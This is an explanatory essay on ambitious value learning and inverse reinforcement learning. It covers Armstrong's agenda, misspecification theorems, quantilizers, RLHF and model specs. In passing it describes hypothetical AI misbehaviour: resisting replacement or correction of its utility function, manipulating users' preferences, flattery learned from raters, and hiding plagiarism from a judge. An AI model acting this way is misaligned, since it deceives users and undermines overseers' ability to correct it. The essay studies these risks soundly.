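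Armstrong chose to use a utility function because it would be stable. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose things it values through its own choices, and will tend to remove the inconsistencies if it can change itself. He expected that people would soon gain more control over their own minds and feel the same pressure to make their preferences consistent. He thought it would be safer to construct a stable function deliberately than to let values drift until they settled. Utility functions are also easy to transfer from one agent or situation to another.

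Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject much of this picture. They argue that preferences do not capture the rich meaning of human values, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. They also deny that rationality requires people or AI systems to maximise expected utility. If they are right, the case for a single utility function is weaker than Armstrong believed, and the weights in his sum may not correspond to anything in the person. He could reply that people trade such values off whenever they choose a job or a place to live, but a choice made once, with regret, doesn't establish a trade-off that someone would want an AI to apply everywhere.

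### Whether people would accept it

People tend to reject values someone else imposes on them, even values they might have chosen themselves. Armstrong predicted that if an AI announced "this is what you really prefer", nearly everyone would answer no. He suggested that the AI could involve the person by building a first version of her preferences and refining it with her. If the result seemed safe, he added, designers might even want the AI to shift her preferences subtly towards it.

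A reader asked why the AI should not just let her change the function, and warned that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and rebel more. The objection is strong because Armstrong limited the AI to short questions to prevent manipulation. Allowing manipulation at the last step would bring back that danger when the AI has already decided what she ought to want.

### Constructing values or discovering them

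If values are constructed, the AI has nothing independent to compare its answer with. One sympathetic reader made this point to Armstrong, arguing that people are made of atoms and have preferences only when somebody describes them in a certain way, so the utility function belongs to the AI's model of a person. In the reader's view, once the designers have chosen a procedure and a model, there are no further "actual preferences" to get right. The reader found this liberating, but expected it to be hard to explain to the public that an AI was going to learn something merely adequate. Armstrong replied that this was one reason he spoke of synthesising or constructing the function instead of learning it. He suggested telling people that their preferences are inconsistent, and that the AI would look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions.

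Armstrong had noticed something similar when he ranked the *Star Wars* films. He was sure which were the best and the worst, but he had to invent the order of the rest using whatever criteria came to mind, and he thought he would have produced a substantially different list in another mood. He had also avoided rankings that would be hard to defend in public, and was not sure whether that was a real meta-preference. So even in his own thinking, he could not always tell what counted as a meta-preference, one of the plan's basic categories.

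A more serious challenge came from a reader who was unsure whether moral facts exist. The reader argued that if some moral theory is true, most people's meta-preferences may lead them away from it, and an AI that locked in their current values would produce a terrible outcome. The reader wanted the world to solve the underlying philosophical questions first, and to coordinate so that competition did not force a decision. Armstrong replied that the more he worked on moral realism, the view that moral facts exist, the less coherent he found it, but that he would include a moral theory if someone gave compelling reasons for it. He also rejected the approach, favoured by many philosophers, of letting people refine their principles and preferences until these all fit together. He thought this too easily favoured simple values, since someone with almost no preferences has nothing left to reconcile.

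Some constructions are better than others, even without a final standard. People could reject a function that recommended total loneliness on the grounds that company can be painful, just as they reject a biography that leaves out its subject's marriage. But they could not settle close calls this way, because there the answer depends on which rule is chosen.

### What became of the agenda

Armstrong thought the plan had at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe and friendly AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful for other methods. He saw many gaps in the details but no large conceptual ones. He added that the researchers who founded the field of AI at Dartmouth could have been just as confident about their plan for a single summer's work.

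By 2022 he was working on a broader version of the purple cube problem. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), another podcast interview, is about how an AI should extend a concept to new cases, such as "mass" to a new theory of physics or "hot dog" to an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread. A method that did this well would help with the hardest step of the 2019 agenda, and would be useful even to designers who never built a complete utility function.

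The most detailed criticism of the agenda came from Charlie Steiner, another researcher interested in value learning. In *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, he liked the outline better than most but thought it had too many parts designed by hand. He compared it to early image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features that large models with more computing power later made unnecessary. He suspected that the step of eliciting partial preferences hid much of the difficulty. He also distrusted meta-preferences, because people often state principles of reasoning that would be disastrous for an AI to follow. Someone replied that a large model might produce values nobody could inspect, which would make people even less likely to accept the result.

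Steiner did not think a bigger model would be enough. An AI trained only to predict people would describe them at whatever level of detail predicts best, but human values are visible only at a level between biology and population statistics. He wanted an AI to learn how people interpret one another, and called this an artificial intentional stance, after Dennett's idea.

In 2022 Steiner set out his own programme in *New year, new research agenda post*. He imagines an AI that builds an enormous variety of predictive models of the world, each with its own claims about what people value, whereas Armstrong collects comparisons from a person's mind. One simple model might have only a few categories, such as "Charlie is dancing" and "Charlie is eating", and include the claim that Charlie likes dancing. The AI scores the models by their accuracy, simplicity and fit with examples that people have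 labelled as good. It then uses the best ones to judge possible plans.

The AI can also revise its scoring rules. In Steiner's example, a smoker's behaviour fits a model in which he simply wants cigarettes, but he would like anyone who models him to treat his smoking as an addiction. The AI finds this wish in its models, adjusts its rules slightly in that direction and runs the process again. Evans and colleagues decided for themselves that such a person's behaviour counted as a lapse, whereas Steiner would let the smoker influence the decision. The first set of rules must still give his wish some influence, so the process starts from a normative assumption.

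"We really don't know how to do value learning," Steiner wrote, and he listed the "miracles" that his sketch still needed. One was a way to make sure that highly scored models contain anything like people. Another was deciding which preferences to treat as biases at the outset. He also considered language models that imitate what people write about values. Language models have improved greatly since then, but better imitation does not answer his objection, which was much like Christiano's objection to a perfect predictor. He remained optimistic, partly because researchers who want to build something useful can replace a question that turns out to have no answer.

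Manipulation is still a problem too. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* calls for definitions of manipulation and of respect for preferences that a capable AI could not exploit. The worry is that an AI's concern for what people want would do little to protect them if the AI could change what they want.

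## Whether an approximately correct model is good enough

Nobody in the debate expected a bias model to be exactly right. Some people thought it did not have to be, because IRL might already work well enough in practice, a slightly wrong model might do only slight harm, or a capable AI might recognise a terrible result despite its designers' mistakes. Others wanted to aim for an adequate answer instead of an exact one, or to build AI systems that pursue their goals less single-mindedly. Evidence for one of these claims is often irrelevant to another.

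### Good predictions and wrong values

One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper was not very troubled by its result. The reviewer wrote that researchers already knew IRL might not recover the true reward function, but that the usual methods "still produce close enough performances" and come with some guarantees. The reviewer also noted that people usually use IRL to mimic someone who is good at a task.

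The reviewer was right about mimicry, as the studies of taxi drivers and map routes show. But a model that is good enough for mimicry may not be good enough for other uses, and Lazzati and Metelli explain why by measuring the loss for each use separately. A perfect copy of someone's habits has no loss at imitation, however badly she chooses, but it may have a large loss when the AI has to plan for her in a new environment. Ambitious value learning needs the planning loss to be small.

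Judging a model by how accurately it predicts behaviour can even favour the wrong account of what someone values. Steinhardt and Evans argued this in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 post that Shah included in his sequence the following year. In one of their examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100, as a student might work through exercises before an exam.

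One model assumes that the student enjoys exercises and predicts that she will do them every day. It is right on 99 days out of 100. A second model assumes that she wants to pass the exam and knows how the exercises help. If it gets every detail right, it predicts all 100 days correctly. But if it slightly overestimates how quickly she tires, and predicts two days off that she doesn't take, it is right on only 98 days. A researcher who chooses the more accurate model will then conclude that she enjoys exercises.

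This error does no harm until circumstances change. If the student could qualify without the exercises, the chosen model would predict that she carries on with them, and an AI that relied on it might keep giving her more. The longer someone works towards a goal, the smaller the share of their actions that reveals it.

An obvious objection is that a real student leaves many more clues, such as which exercises she picks and when she stops. Steinhardt and Evans thought this reasonable, but they warned that a model can be right about the underlying structure and still predict less accurately. In linguistics, researchers had expected language models with grammatical trees to predict text better than models that treat a sentence as a chain of words, but the tree models did worse. Steinhardt and Evans suggested concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward function, but a researcher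 would need some idea of the person's values to know which predictions those are.

Testing the model in more situations doesn't always help either. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking makes correct predictions in this imaginary case and in many others, but people reject it because of what they know about addiction.

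Mistakes about things other than biases can also distort the inferred values. If a learner wrongly assumes that an action was available to a person, it may infer that she strongly wanted to avoid that action. If it assumes that people have perfect memories, it may infer that someone who keeps forgetting her passwords likes resetting them.

### How an error in the bias model spreads

Shah's hope was more specific than the reviewer's. Researchers who write down a bias model risk getting it wrong, but he suggested in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that a model with only minor errors might still lead to good results. This requires smaller errors in the bias model to lead to smaller errors in the inferred values.

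Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) tested whether an approximately correct model is good enough in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the error in the bias model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the person's and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. If a driver takes the river road on 73% of mornings and the model predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.11. The reward function contains one or more unknown numbers, and the learner picks the values that make the observed actions most probable. The error in the reward function is the squared distance between these values and the true ones.

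Their first, discouraging result is that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small divergence can lead to a huge error in the inferred reward function. In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. If she picks 0.99, a learner that uses the Boltzmann formula infers that she likes high numbers. But suppose that people who like low numbers have an odd habit that makes them a billion times more likely than the formula predicts to pick a number in an interval a trillionth wide around 0.99. The habit affects fewer than one in a thousand of their choices, so the formula describes them almost perfectly. Yet anyone who picks a number in that interval almost certainly likes low numbers.

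Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, since the habit has to occur at exactly the points the learner happens to observe. They then prove a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

Here the divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters, and c is a positive number that exists only if choices respond smoothly to rewards. Roughly, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more valuable to her. If this condition holds, halving the divergence halves the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

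They also ran experiments in three grid worlds, where simulated walkers headed for a goal whose value the learner had to infer. The walkers could fall into lava on the way or settle for a nearer stop worth one point, and 30% of their moves went in the wrong direction. Some walkers underestimated this risk and others undervalued the future, but the learner assumed they did neither. Small divergences from the learner's assumptions produced small errors in the inferred value of the goal.

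The same was true of Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these players, then gave the learner a model of the player that mixed near-perfect play with the imitation. As the share of imitation rose, the error in the inferred position fell smoothly.

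This is the best evidence for Shah's hope, but the experiments were very simple. Each had only one unknown number, and everyone who plays Lunar Lander wants to land on the pad. Hong and colleagues also assume that a correct bias model would lead to a single reward function, which leaves out the ambiguity that worried Armstrong and Mindermann.

The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. For a person who undervalues the future, Hong and colleagues' upper limit on the divergence depends on the number of possible actions and on the true and assumed discount factors. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.99, the limit is 900, thousands of times the divergence in the driver example. Hong and colleagues also warn that someone who relies on the guarantee when its condition doesn't hold could get a catastrophically wrong reward function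 without knowing it.

### What counts as close

The squared distance between two reward functions can be a misleading guide to whether they lead to the same choices. Suppose a driver values the river road at 1 and the motorway at 0. A reward function that gives them 100 and 0 is 99 units away but would lead to the same choices. If she values the roads at 0.01 and 0, a function that gives them −0.01 and 0 is only 0.02 units away but reverses her preference.

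*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) uses a yes-or-no test, rather than a distance, to decide whether an inferred reward function is close enough to the true one. In one version, the inferred function passes if it has the same best policies as the true one. In a stricter version, it must rank all policies in the same order.

They found that a learner that assumes perfect rationality cannot tolerate any error in that assumption. A learner that uses the Boltzmann formula still identifies the best policies if people take every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. The woman who values salad but buys doughnuts on four days out of five does not meet this condition. To get the whole ranking right, the learner can be wrong only about β, which measures how rational she is.

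None of the standard models passed either test if the learner was wrong about the person's discount factor or the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate expected nearly correct values to give similar results, and left this for later work.

Skalse and Abate (2024) returned to the question with a graded measure in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They use a distance called STARC, which removes differences between reward functions that never affect how they rank policies, rescales both functions to the same size and compares them. A distance of 0 means the two functions rank policies the same way, and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order. Almost all pairs of reward functions, including unrelated ones, are about 0.5 apart.

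By this measure, they could not guarantee an error below 0.5 if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, because of the ambiguity that remains even when the planner is known. Adding Φ(s) to the reward in each situation leaves choices unchanged only if the discounted subtractions of Φ cancel it. If the learner assumes γ = 0.98 and the true value is 0.99, 1% of Φ is left over. Suppose Φ is 1,000 for one village on the driver's route and zero elsewhere. The learner would treat the new reward function as equivalent to the original, but by the true discount factor it gives her 10 extra points whenever she enters the village, which could outweigh everything she cares about.

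The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about the effects of actions. Both errors are realistic, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

Skalse and Abate also prove that in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, a tiny change in the observed policy can turn the inferred reward function into nearly its opposite. For example, suppose the river road is worth 0.01 more to a driver than the motorway. With β at 1, she takes it on 50.25% of mornings. If a small flaw in the model or data makes this look like 49.75%, the learner infers that she prefers the motorway.

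Hong and colleagues found only modest errors from a wrong discount factor, but they averaged over data, while Skalse and Abate considered the worst case. Hong and colleagues also let the learner adjust only a few numbers, so it could not add 1,000 points to a village. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a smaller set of candidate reward functions might avoid some of their results, as long as the true function is in it. They also describe a version for cases where the true function is probably simple and the learner looks for simple ones. Narrowing the candidates this way means assuming something about what people value.

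The nearly indifferent driver loses 0.01 points if she is sent down the wrong road. A driver who cares a great deal but is very erratic, with β at 0.001 and the river road worth 10 points more to her, would behave identically but lose 10 points. Both mistakes are complete reversals under the STARC distance, because it doesn't depend on how strong a preference is. Measuring the harm would require knowing how rational the driver is.

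Choosing a measure of distance is therefore a normative assumption, because it determines which errors matter. Few people would defend a measure that puts a preference close to its opposite, but other choices are harder to agree on. If an AI is right about 99 of a woman's everyday preferences and wrong about whether she wants children, a measure that counts errors would put the AI's model very close to her values, but she would probably disagree.

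Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing a measure of error that fits the task and reporting the worst case. In their example, a person values balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2. The learner has to estimate how much she prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. The true answer is 0.39. The learner gets six pieces of feedback about what she likes, and the reward functions that fit this feedback give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. Lazzati and Metelli use the midpoint, 0.2, which can be off by at most 0.82. A learner that picked any fitting function arbitrarily could be off by as much as 1.64.

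The result leaves open which policy she prefers, but it does show the designers that they need more feedback before they act. The limit of 0.82 holds only if the true reward function is among those that fit, so a wrong assumption about how her choices reflect her values could invalidate it.

Armstrong's plan to construct an adequate utility function has no exact target, so it needs no measure of distance from one. Designers instead need a standard for what is acceptable, and choosing that standard is also a normative assumption. The results about distance presuppose a true reward function, so they don't apply directly. But an adequate function can still be sensitive to small changes in how designers build it. In Armstrong's procedure, for example, the advice about the cake depended on whether a wish to resist cravings reduced their weight by 0.15 or by 15%.

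### Small errors in powerful systems

A powerful AI searches for whatever scores highest by its utility function. If an error gives one terrible outcome a very high score, the search will find it. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study when this can happen in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their simplest model, people give every possible state of the world a value from 0 to 1. Designers train an AI until its values match theirs in all but a small share of states, then let it become more and more powerful. Cross and colleagues call the AI's values catastrophic if this process leads to the worst state by human standards.

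Their example is an AI that controls a railway junction with two switches. Two trains are approaching, and if both turn, they crash.

| State | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three states out of four but still crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, disagreement about a single state is enough to make catastrophic values possible. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million states, so the designers' test would have to rule out even a single error among them. If people consider some states perfect, catastrophic values are possible only if the AI is wrong about all of those and at least one more.

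In a second model, the world varies continuously, and the AI may differ from people by up to a small tolerance in most cases and by more in a small share of them. However strict this test is, the AI can still have catastrophic values, because it can place a very high value on the worst state and a tiny range of states around it.

A third model is closer to what might go wrong with learned human values. The AI cares about everything people care about, but trades these things off differently. A restaurant's AI, for example, cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It will never choose an option if another is better on one measure and no worse on the other. But it may give up customer satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

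These theorems show that catastrophic values can pass a test, but not that they often will. Cross and colleagues call the spiked function unnatural and expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. To calculate the risk, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each function. They mention a simplicity prior, but note that its probabilities depend on the choice of language, as in the debate about Occam's razor. Their results rule out a general guarantee that a slightly wrong model is safe, but such a model may still usually be safe.

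Armstrong argued in his research agenda that an intelligent AI would avoid disasters of this kind. He accepted that any practical approximation of his procedure would probably be far from the ideal by a formal measure of distance, but thought the resulting world would still rank highly by the ideal utility function. He reasoned, for example, that most people can see that total loneliness would violate their preferences, so a very intelligent AI should see it too. He found it hard to imagine a failure that people would clearly recognise but a smart AI would not.

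A reader objected that Armstrong's procedure produces a utility function that designers then give to the AI, so the AI's intelligence cannot improve the procedure. Armstrong replied that he assumed the AI itself would approximate the ideal procedure. The reader then asked how designers could tell an AI to do that. Armstrong suggested giving the AI a definition of the ideal, a way to connect that definition to the real world and some valid ways to approximate it, but agreed that this needed more research.

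In the railway example, the AI at the junction may know that people hate crashes, but this makes no difference because it values the crash at 1.0. Armstrong's argument applies only to an AI whose goal is to follow the ideal procedure, and designers could make a mistake in specifying that goal too. The argument also covers only failures that people would clearly recognise. For example, someone could live for years with an AI that wrongly treated her love of cake as a lapse, without ever being sure that it was wrong.

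### Optimising less hard

Shah explains in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that making an AI uncertain about its utility function is not enough to protect people. Once the AI has taken in all possible information about what people want, it will average the remaining candidate functions, weighted by their probabilities, and maximise the result. That result is still a single function, and it may be wrong. For example, an AI that assigns 90% probability to the health account refuses the cake every time, just as if it were certain. Shah adds that most researchers don't see uncertainty as a solution to this problem, though it can be helpful for other reasons.

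Another option is to change how the AI uses its utility function. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a design called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her proposal, gives the example of an AI that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. An AI that maximised its winnings might cause one if that were the most profitable plan.

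A quantilizer starts with a range of actions and a probability for each, such as how often people take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the total probability and picks at random from what is left, in proportion to the original probabilities. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was at the start:

P(action chosen) ≤ (1/q) × P(action at the start)

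Suppose human signallers at the railway junction send both trains straight 90% of the time, turn only train 2 in 6% of cases, turn only train 1 in 3.99% and cause a crash in 0.01%. A quantilizer with q = 10% that uses the AI's faulty values from the table ranks the crash first, but the crash takes up only 0.01 of the 10 percentage points the quantilizer keeps. The remaining 9.99 points go to sending both trains straight.

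| | Signallers | Quantilizer, q = 10% | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 90% | 99.9% | 0% |
| One train turns | 9.99% | 0% | 0% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Average value to people | 0.868 | 0.899 | 0 |

By the human values in the table, the quantilizer does slightly better than the signallers, despite its wrong utility function, but it crashes ten times as often. A real railway would consider a crash far worse than the table implies and would reject this trade-off, so the designers need to know something about human values to choose q. If they set q at 0.01%, the quantilizer keeps only the crash and behaves like the maximiser.

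Cross and colleagues recommend designs of this kind over relying entirely on training before an AI is released. If people discovered a mistake in the AI's values, they might also find a quantilizer easier to redirect than a maximiser, which might try to prevent the correction.

A quantilizer protects people only from errors that would lead the AI to do something they rarely do. The woman at the lunch counter buys doughnuts on four days out of five. If the AI starts from her usual choices and wrongly believes that she values doughnuts more than salad, a quantilizer with q = 10% buys her a doughnut every time. The AI still needs a good model of her biases to correct the mistakes she makes most often.

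The protection also weakens over a long series of decisions. If the quantilizer chooses separately at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be if a person were choosing. Choosing whole plans at once avoids this, but limits the AI to plans that people might plausibly have come up with. Designers could lower q to get results further beyond what people achieve, but this would weaken the protection against errors in the utility function by the same factor.

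## What researchers concluded in 2018 and 2019, and what they did next

When Shah started working on AI safety, he thought that researchers should infer the correct utility function and build an AI to maximise it. About 15 months later, he had given up that view. He explained why in a 2018 podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*.

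### Impossible in general, very hard in practice

The only thing Shah called impossible was learning values from behaviour without assuming anything about how the two are related. In his version of the sign flip, a man who picks an apple over an orange may like apples, or he may always choose the fruit he dislikes. People rarely hesitate between these explanations, so Shah thought they must rely on fairly simple assumptions that researchers could copy.

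Shah suggested two assumptions: people choose close to the best option when the consequences are obvious, and they become less likely to find it as a task takes more calculation. The first rules out a man who always picks the fruit he dislikes. A learner that made both assumptions would treat someone's choice of an apple as good evidence of what they like, but would not take Lee Sedol's losing moves as a sign that he wanted to lose. Shah admitted that someone would still have to decide when consequences are obvious.

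His experiments with simulated walkers left him undecided, though more pessimistic than optimistic. He told the interviewer that learning people's biases seemed like a "really hard problem" and that he was "not sure how we get around it." In January 2020 he published a long survey of the field, the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, in which he described ambitious value learning as hard and existing methods as fragile when the model of human error is wrong. He also noted that nobody had proved that a preference for simplicity fails to separate beliefs from values. A few months later, in a talk called *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, he said that the theorem covers a more general case than anyone needs to solve, and that the real problem is "merely very, very difficult".

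Shah had another objection that would apply even to a perfect bias model. If people could one day copy themselves as software, someone who believes in one vote per person would have to accept that a candidate could win an election by making millions of copies of himself. Most people have never had to think about this, so an accurate account of what they value now gives the wrong answer or none. Shah expected that an AI which maximised those values far into the future would go wrong unpredictably.

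Armstrong had met the same difficulty with the purple objects on his robot's conveyor belt, and he wanted to work out in advance how to extend people's concepts. Shah preferred to wait until people had reached the new situation and formed opinions about it, and then learn those opinions. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked why an AI could not keep updating its utility function as people change. Shah saw two problems. An AI that maximises today's function has a reason to stop anyone from replacing that function, because a new one would give today's goals a lower score. It might also start long projects that people could not undo once they had changed their minds.

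Others disagreed with Armstrong about what to do first. Shah wrote in his review that any solution would need the core parts of Armstrong's agenda, such as a theory of what people's values are in extreme situations. But he did not think researchers had to solve these problems before building powerful AI, or that the solutions had to be explicit.

A reader of *Future directions for ambitious value learning* thought that both the utility function and the attempt to learn it were premature. The reader compared values to laws, which people update by some process of reasoning when something new appears that the laws do not cover. A utility function written for the old world does not include that process. The reader therefore wanted researchers to study the psychology of human values first and derive utility functions later. Psychology could show how people revise their values, although someone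 would still have to judge which revisions are improvements.

### Whether a safe AI needs a utility function

Researchers had pursued ambitious value learning because they thought they had no choice. In *Ambitious Value Learning*, an announcement for a reading group in Cambridge, Garriga Alonso (2019) called it the "traditional" agenda in AI safety and almost the only option for anyone who expects AI to pursue long-term goals. Shah went back to the reasons for expecting AI to pursue such goals in the second part of his sequence *Value Learning*.

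The usual argument starts with someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. She will pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink she started with, so a trader can take her money indefinitely. People would not be able to exploit an AI much more intelligent than they are in this way. Theorems in decision theory show that an agent that cannot be exploited like this acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. If so, designers can influence only which function it is, and a slightly wrong one may be disastrous.

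Shah objected that the conclusion is empty, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Such a function can simply reward an agent for whatever it does, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. Knowing that an AI maximises some utility function therefore doesn't help us predict whether it will seize resources or resist correction.

He illustrated this with a pocket calculator. Describing it as an agent that wants to give correct answers predicts its behaviour until someone breaks it with a hammer. An agent with that goal would still try to answer 8 to 5 + 3, and would have protected itself from hammers if it could, whereas anyone who knows how calculators work expects a broken one to do nothing.

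Shah still thought people would probably build AI systems that pursue goals, and that a system maximising a simple utility function would be dangerous. But if the danger comes from a design that people choose, they can choose a different one. He was most interested in corrigible AI, which tries to help people, asks them when it is unsure and leaves them in control. He also suggested that an AI could learn norms. Many people have felt the urge to smash a glass in a restaurant, but almost nobody does it, so an AI that followed the norm against it would behave acceptably without knowing how much anyone values glasses.

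His argument shows that mathematics alone does not force designers to find the right utility function, but not that the alternatives will work or that companies will prefer them. In his review he accepted that there are strong intuitive reasons to expect goal-directed AI by default. He also reported attempts to repair the original argument by restricting the class of utility functions, which would exclude the trick.

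Giving up the utility function reduces the bias problem but doesn't remove it, because any AI that learns from people has to interpret what they tell it. If a tired traveller approves a 5 a.m. flight, her assistant must decide whether she meant it. If it guesses wrong, she has one bad journey and can complain afterwards. Ambitious value learning had to get all such guesses right in a single attempt, for every situation people might ever face.

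### Training on comparisons

By then, many researchers were already teaching AI systems narrower things than human values. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In its experiments, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. About 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, were enough to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Developers later used the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots. Shah went to DeepMind, where he also worked on learning from human feedback.

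The method needs a rule that connects choices to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β set to 1. If 75% of raters prefer answer A, the model sets A's reward higher than the other answer's by log 3, or about 1.1. Christiano and his colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. With that assumption, even a very large difference in reward predicts only 95% agreement.

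Both versions still treat an error as a preference if most raters share it. Suppose 60% of raters choose an answer that flatters them over a more accurate one. The model gives the flattering answer a reward log 1.5, or about 0.4, higher, and hiring ten times as many raters only makes that estimate more precise. A chatbot trained to maximise the reward will flatter people. Evans and colleagues could have added a term for flattery, as they did for temptation, but they would first have had to decide that liking the flattering answer was a mistake.

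In his talk, Shah treated the limits of human judgement as a central problem for the whole approach. Even an AI that learns from evaluations, and so can outdo its supervisors, cannot discover good behaviour that they would fail to recognise. By contrast, he said, AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked absurd to experts but proved crucial. It could find the move because the rules of Go determine who wins.

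Researchers hoped to get around this by approximating what a person would decide after thinking for, say, 1,000 years. One proposal, iterated amplification, has an AI help a person break a question into smaller ones, then trains a new AI to give the combined answer directly. Another, debate, has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than telling one. These methods could correct mistakes that people would notice with more time and help, but not mistakes that survive long reflection. They also treat reflection as the standard, which is again a normative assumption.

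A judge who thinks for longer may also miss what she cannot see. Shah imagined an AI that has to write an original novel and has access to a library. It copies passages from five books, and the result reads very well. The judge would have to search thousands of books to discover the copying, unless she could see how the AI had produced the text.

The simple model of human choice has remained popular. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, and 79% did not define values. These figures partly reflect the choice of papers, which the team found by collecting work that cited four influential papers on learning from human feedback. They endorse Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' call for richer models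 of how people act on their values with limited rationality.

### What language models know about mistakes

In his review, Shah mentioned the hope that an AI might understand people well enough to do what they mean when they give it instructions in ordinary language. Within a few years, language models made this hope far more realistic. Developers who accept the judgements in a model's training text as roughly correct are making the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows is needed.

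In his 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch, argued that this had weakened an old case for pessimism, the belief that people would find it extremely hard to specify what they value. In a well-known 2007 parable illustrating that belief, by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks a wish-granting device to get her far away from it, and the device blows up the building, which throws her body clear. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could judge ordinary outcomes about as well as a person, so anyone who asked it would learn that the explosion was not what the man wanted. He concluded that people had something close to a usable function from outcomes to human judgements, sooner than the pessimists seemed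 to expect.

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the argument. MIRI, he said, had always expected a highly capable AI to understand human values, since it would need to predict people. The hard part was making the AI care about them. Barnett had anticipated this reply. He claimed that people could now obtain an explicit description of their values good enough for other uses, such as scoring another system's behaviour, not that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand people or that GPT-4 had solved alignment.

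Barnett's evidence bears directly on the debate about bias models, whatever MIRI had meant. Language models have learned many of the shared assumptions that, in Armstrong's view, make it possible in practice to infer values, and nobody had to program those assumptions in.

Shared assumptions do not cover the cases where people disagree. A model can describe both the health and the pleasure account of the woman who refuses cake at noon and eats it at night, but text written by people who disagree cannot establish which is right. A model that is accurate in ordinary cases may also fail under a powerful search, as Cross and colleagues showed with their railway junction.

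Training can also pull a model away from what it has learned from text. Many textbooks discuss Linda the bank teller, so a language model can answer the question about her correctly until its developers train it on the judgments of raters who mostly choose the wrong answer. Even then, it may be able to explain the mistake if someone asks about it differently.

### Writing the assumptions down

Developers also give their models written descriptions of how to behave, often called model specs. Leading AI developers around the world have begun to publish them, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026). Sören Mindermann, who proved the 2018 theorem with Armstrong, is a co-author of the paper.

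OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Models should treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, within firm limits that OpenAI sets. In the terms of the 2018 debate, this is a normative assumption that gives what someone asks for more weight than what she habitually does or what a model predicts she would prefer.

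OpenAI also says what a model should do when it suspects a user is making a mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise the point and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction that the user will change their mind "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI reasons that a model which privately decides what someone really wants is substituting its own judgement for theirs. Armstrong and Mindermann had raised the same worry about an AI that takes control away from irrational people.

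Suppose the woman with the cake asks an assistant at night to order her a slice. If she has told it that she is trying to eat better, it can remind her, but it orders the cake if she still wants it. The assistant does not have to determine whether the health account or the pleasure account is true, because OpenAI has decided that the choice is hers. The drawback is that if someone gives in every night and wishes she did not, the assistant still orders the cake after reminding her.

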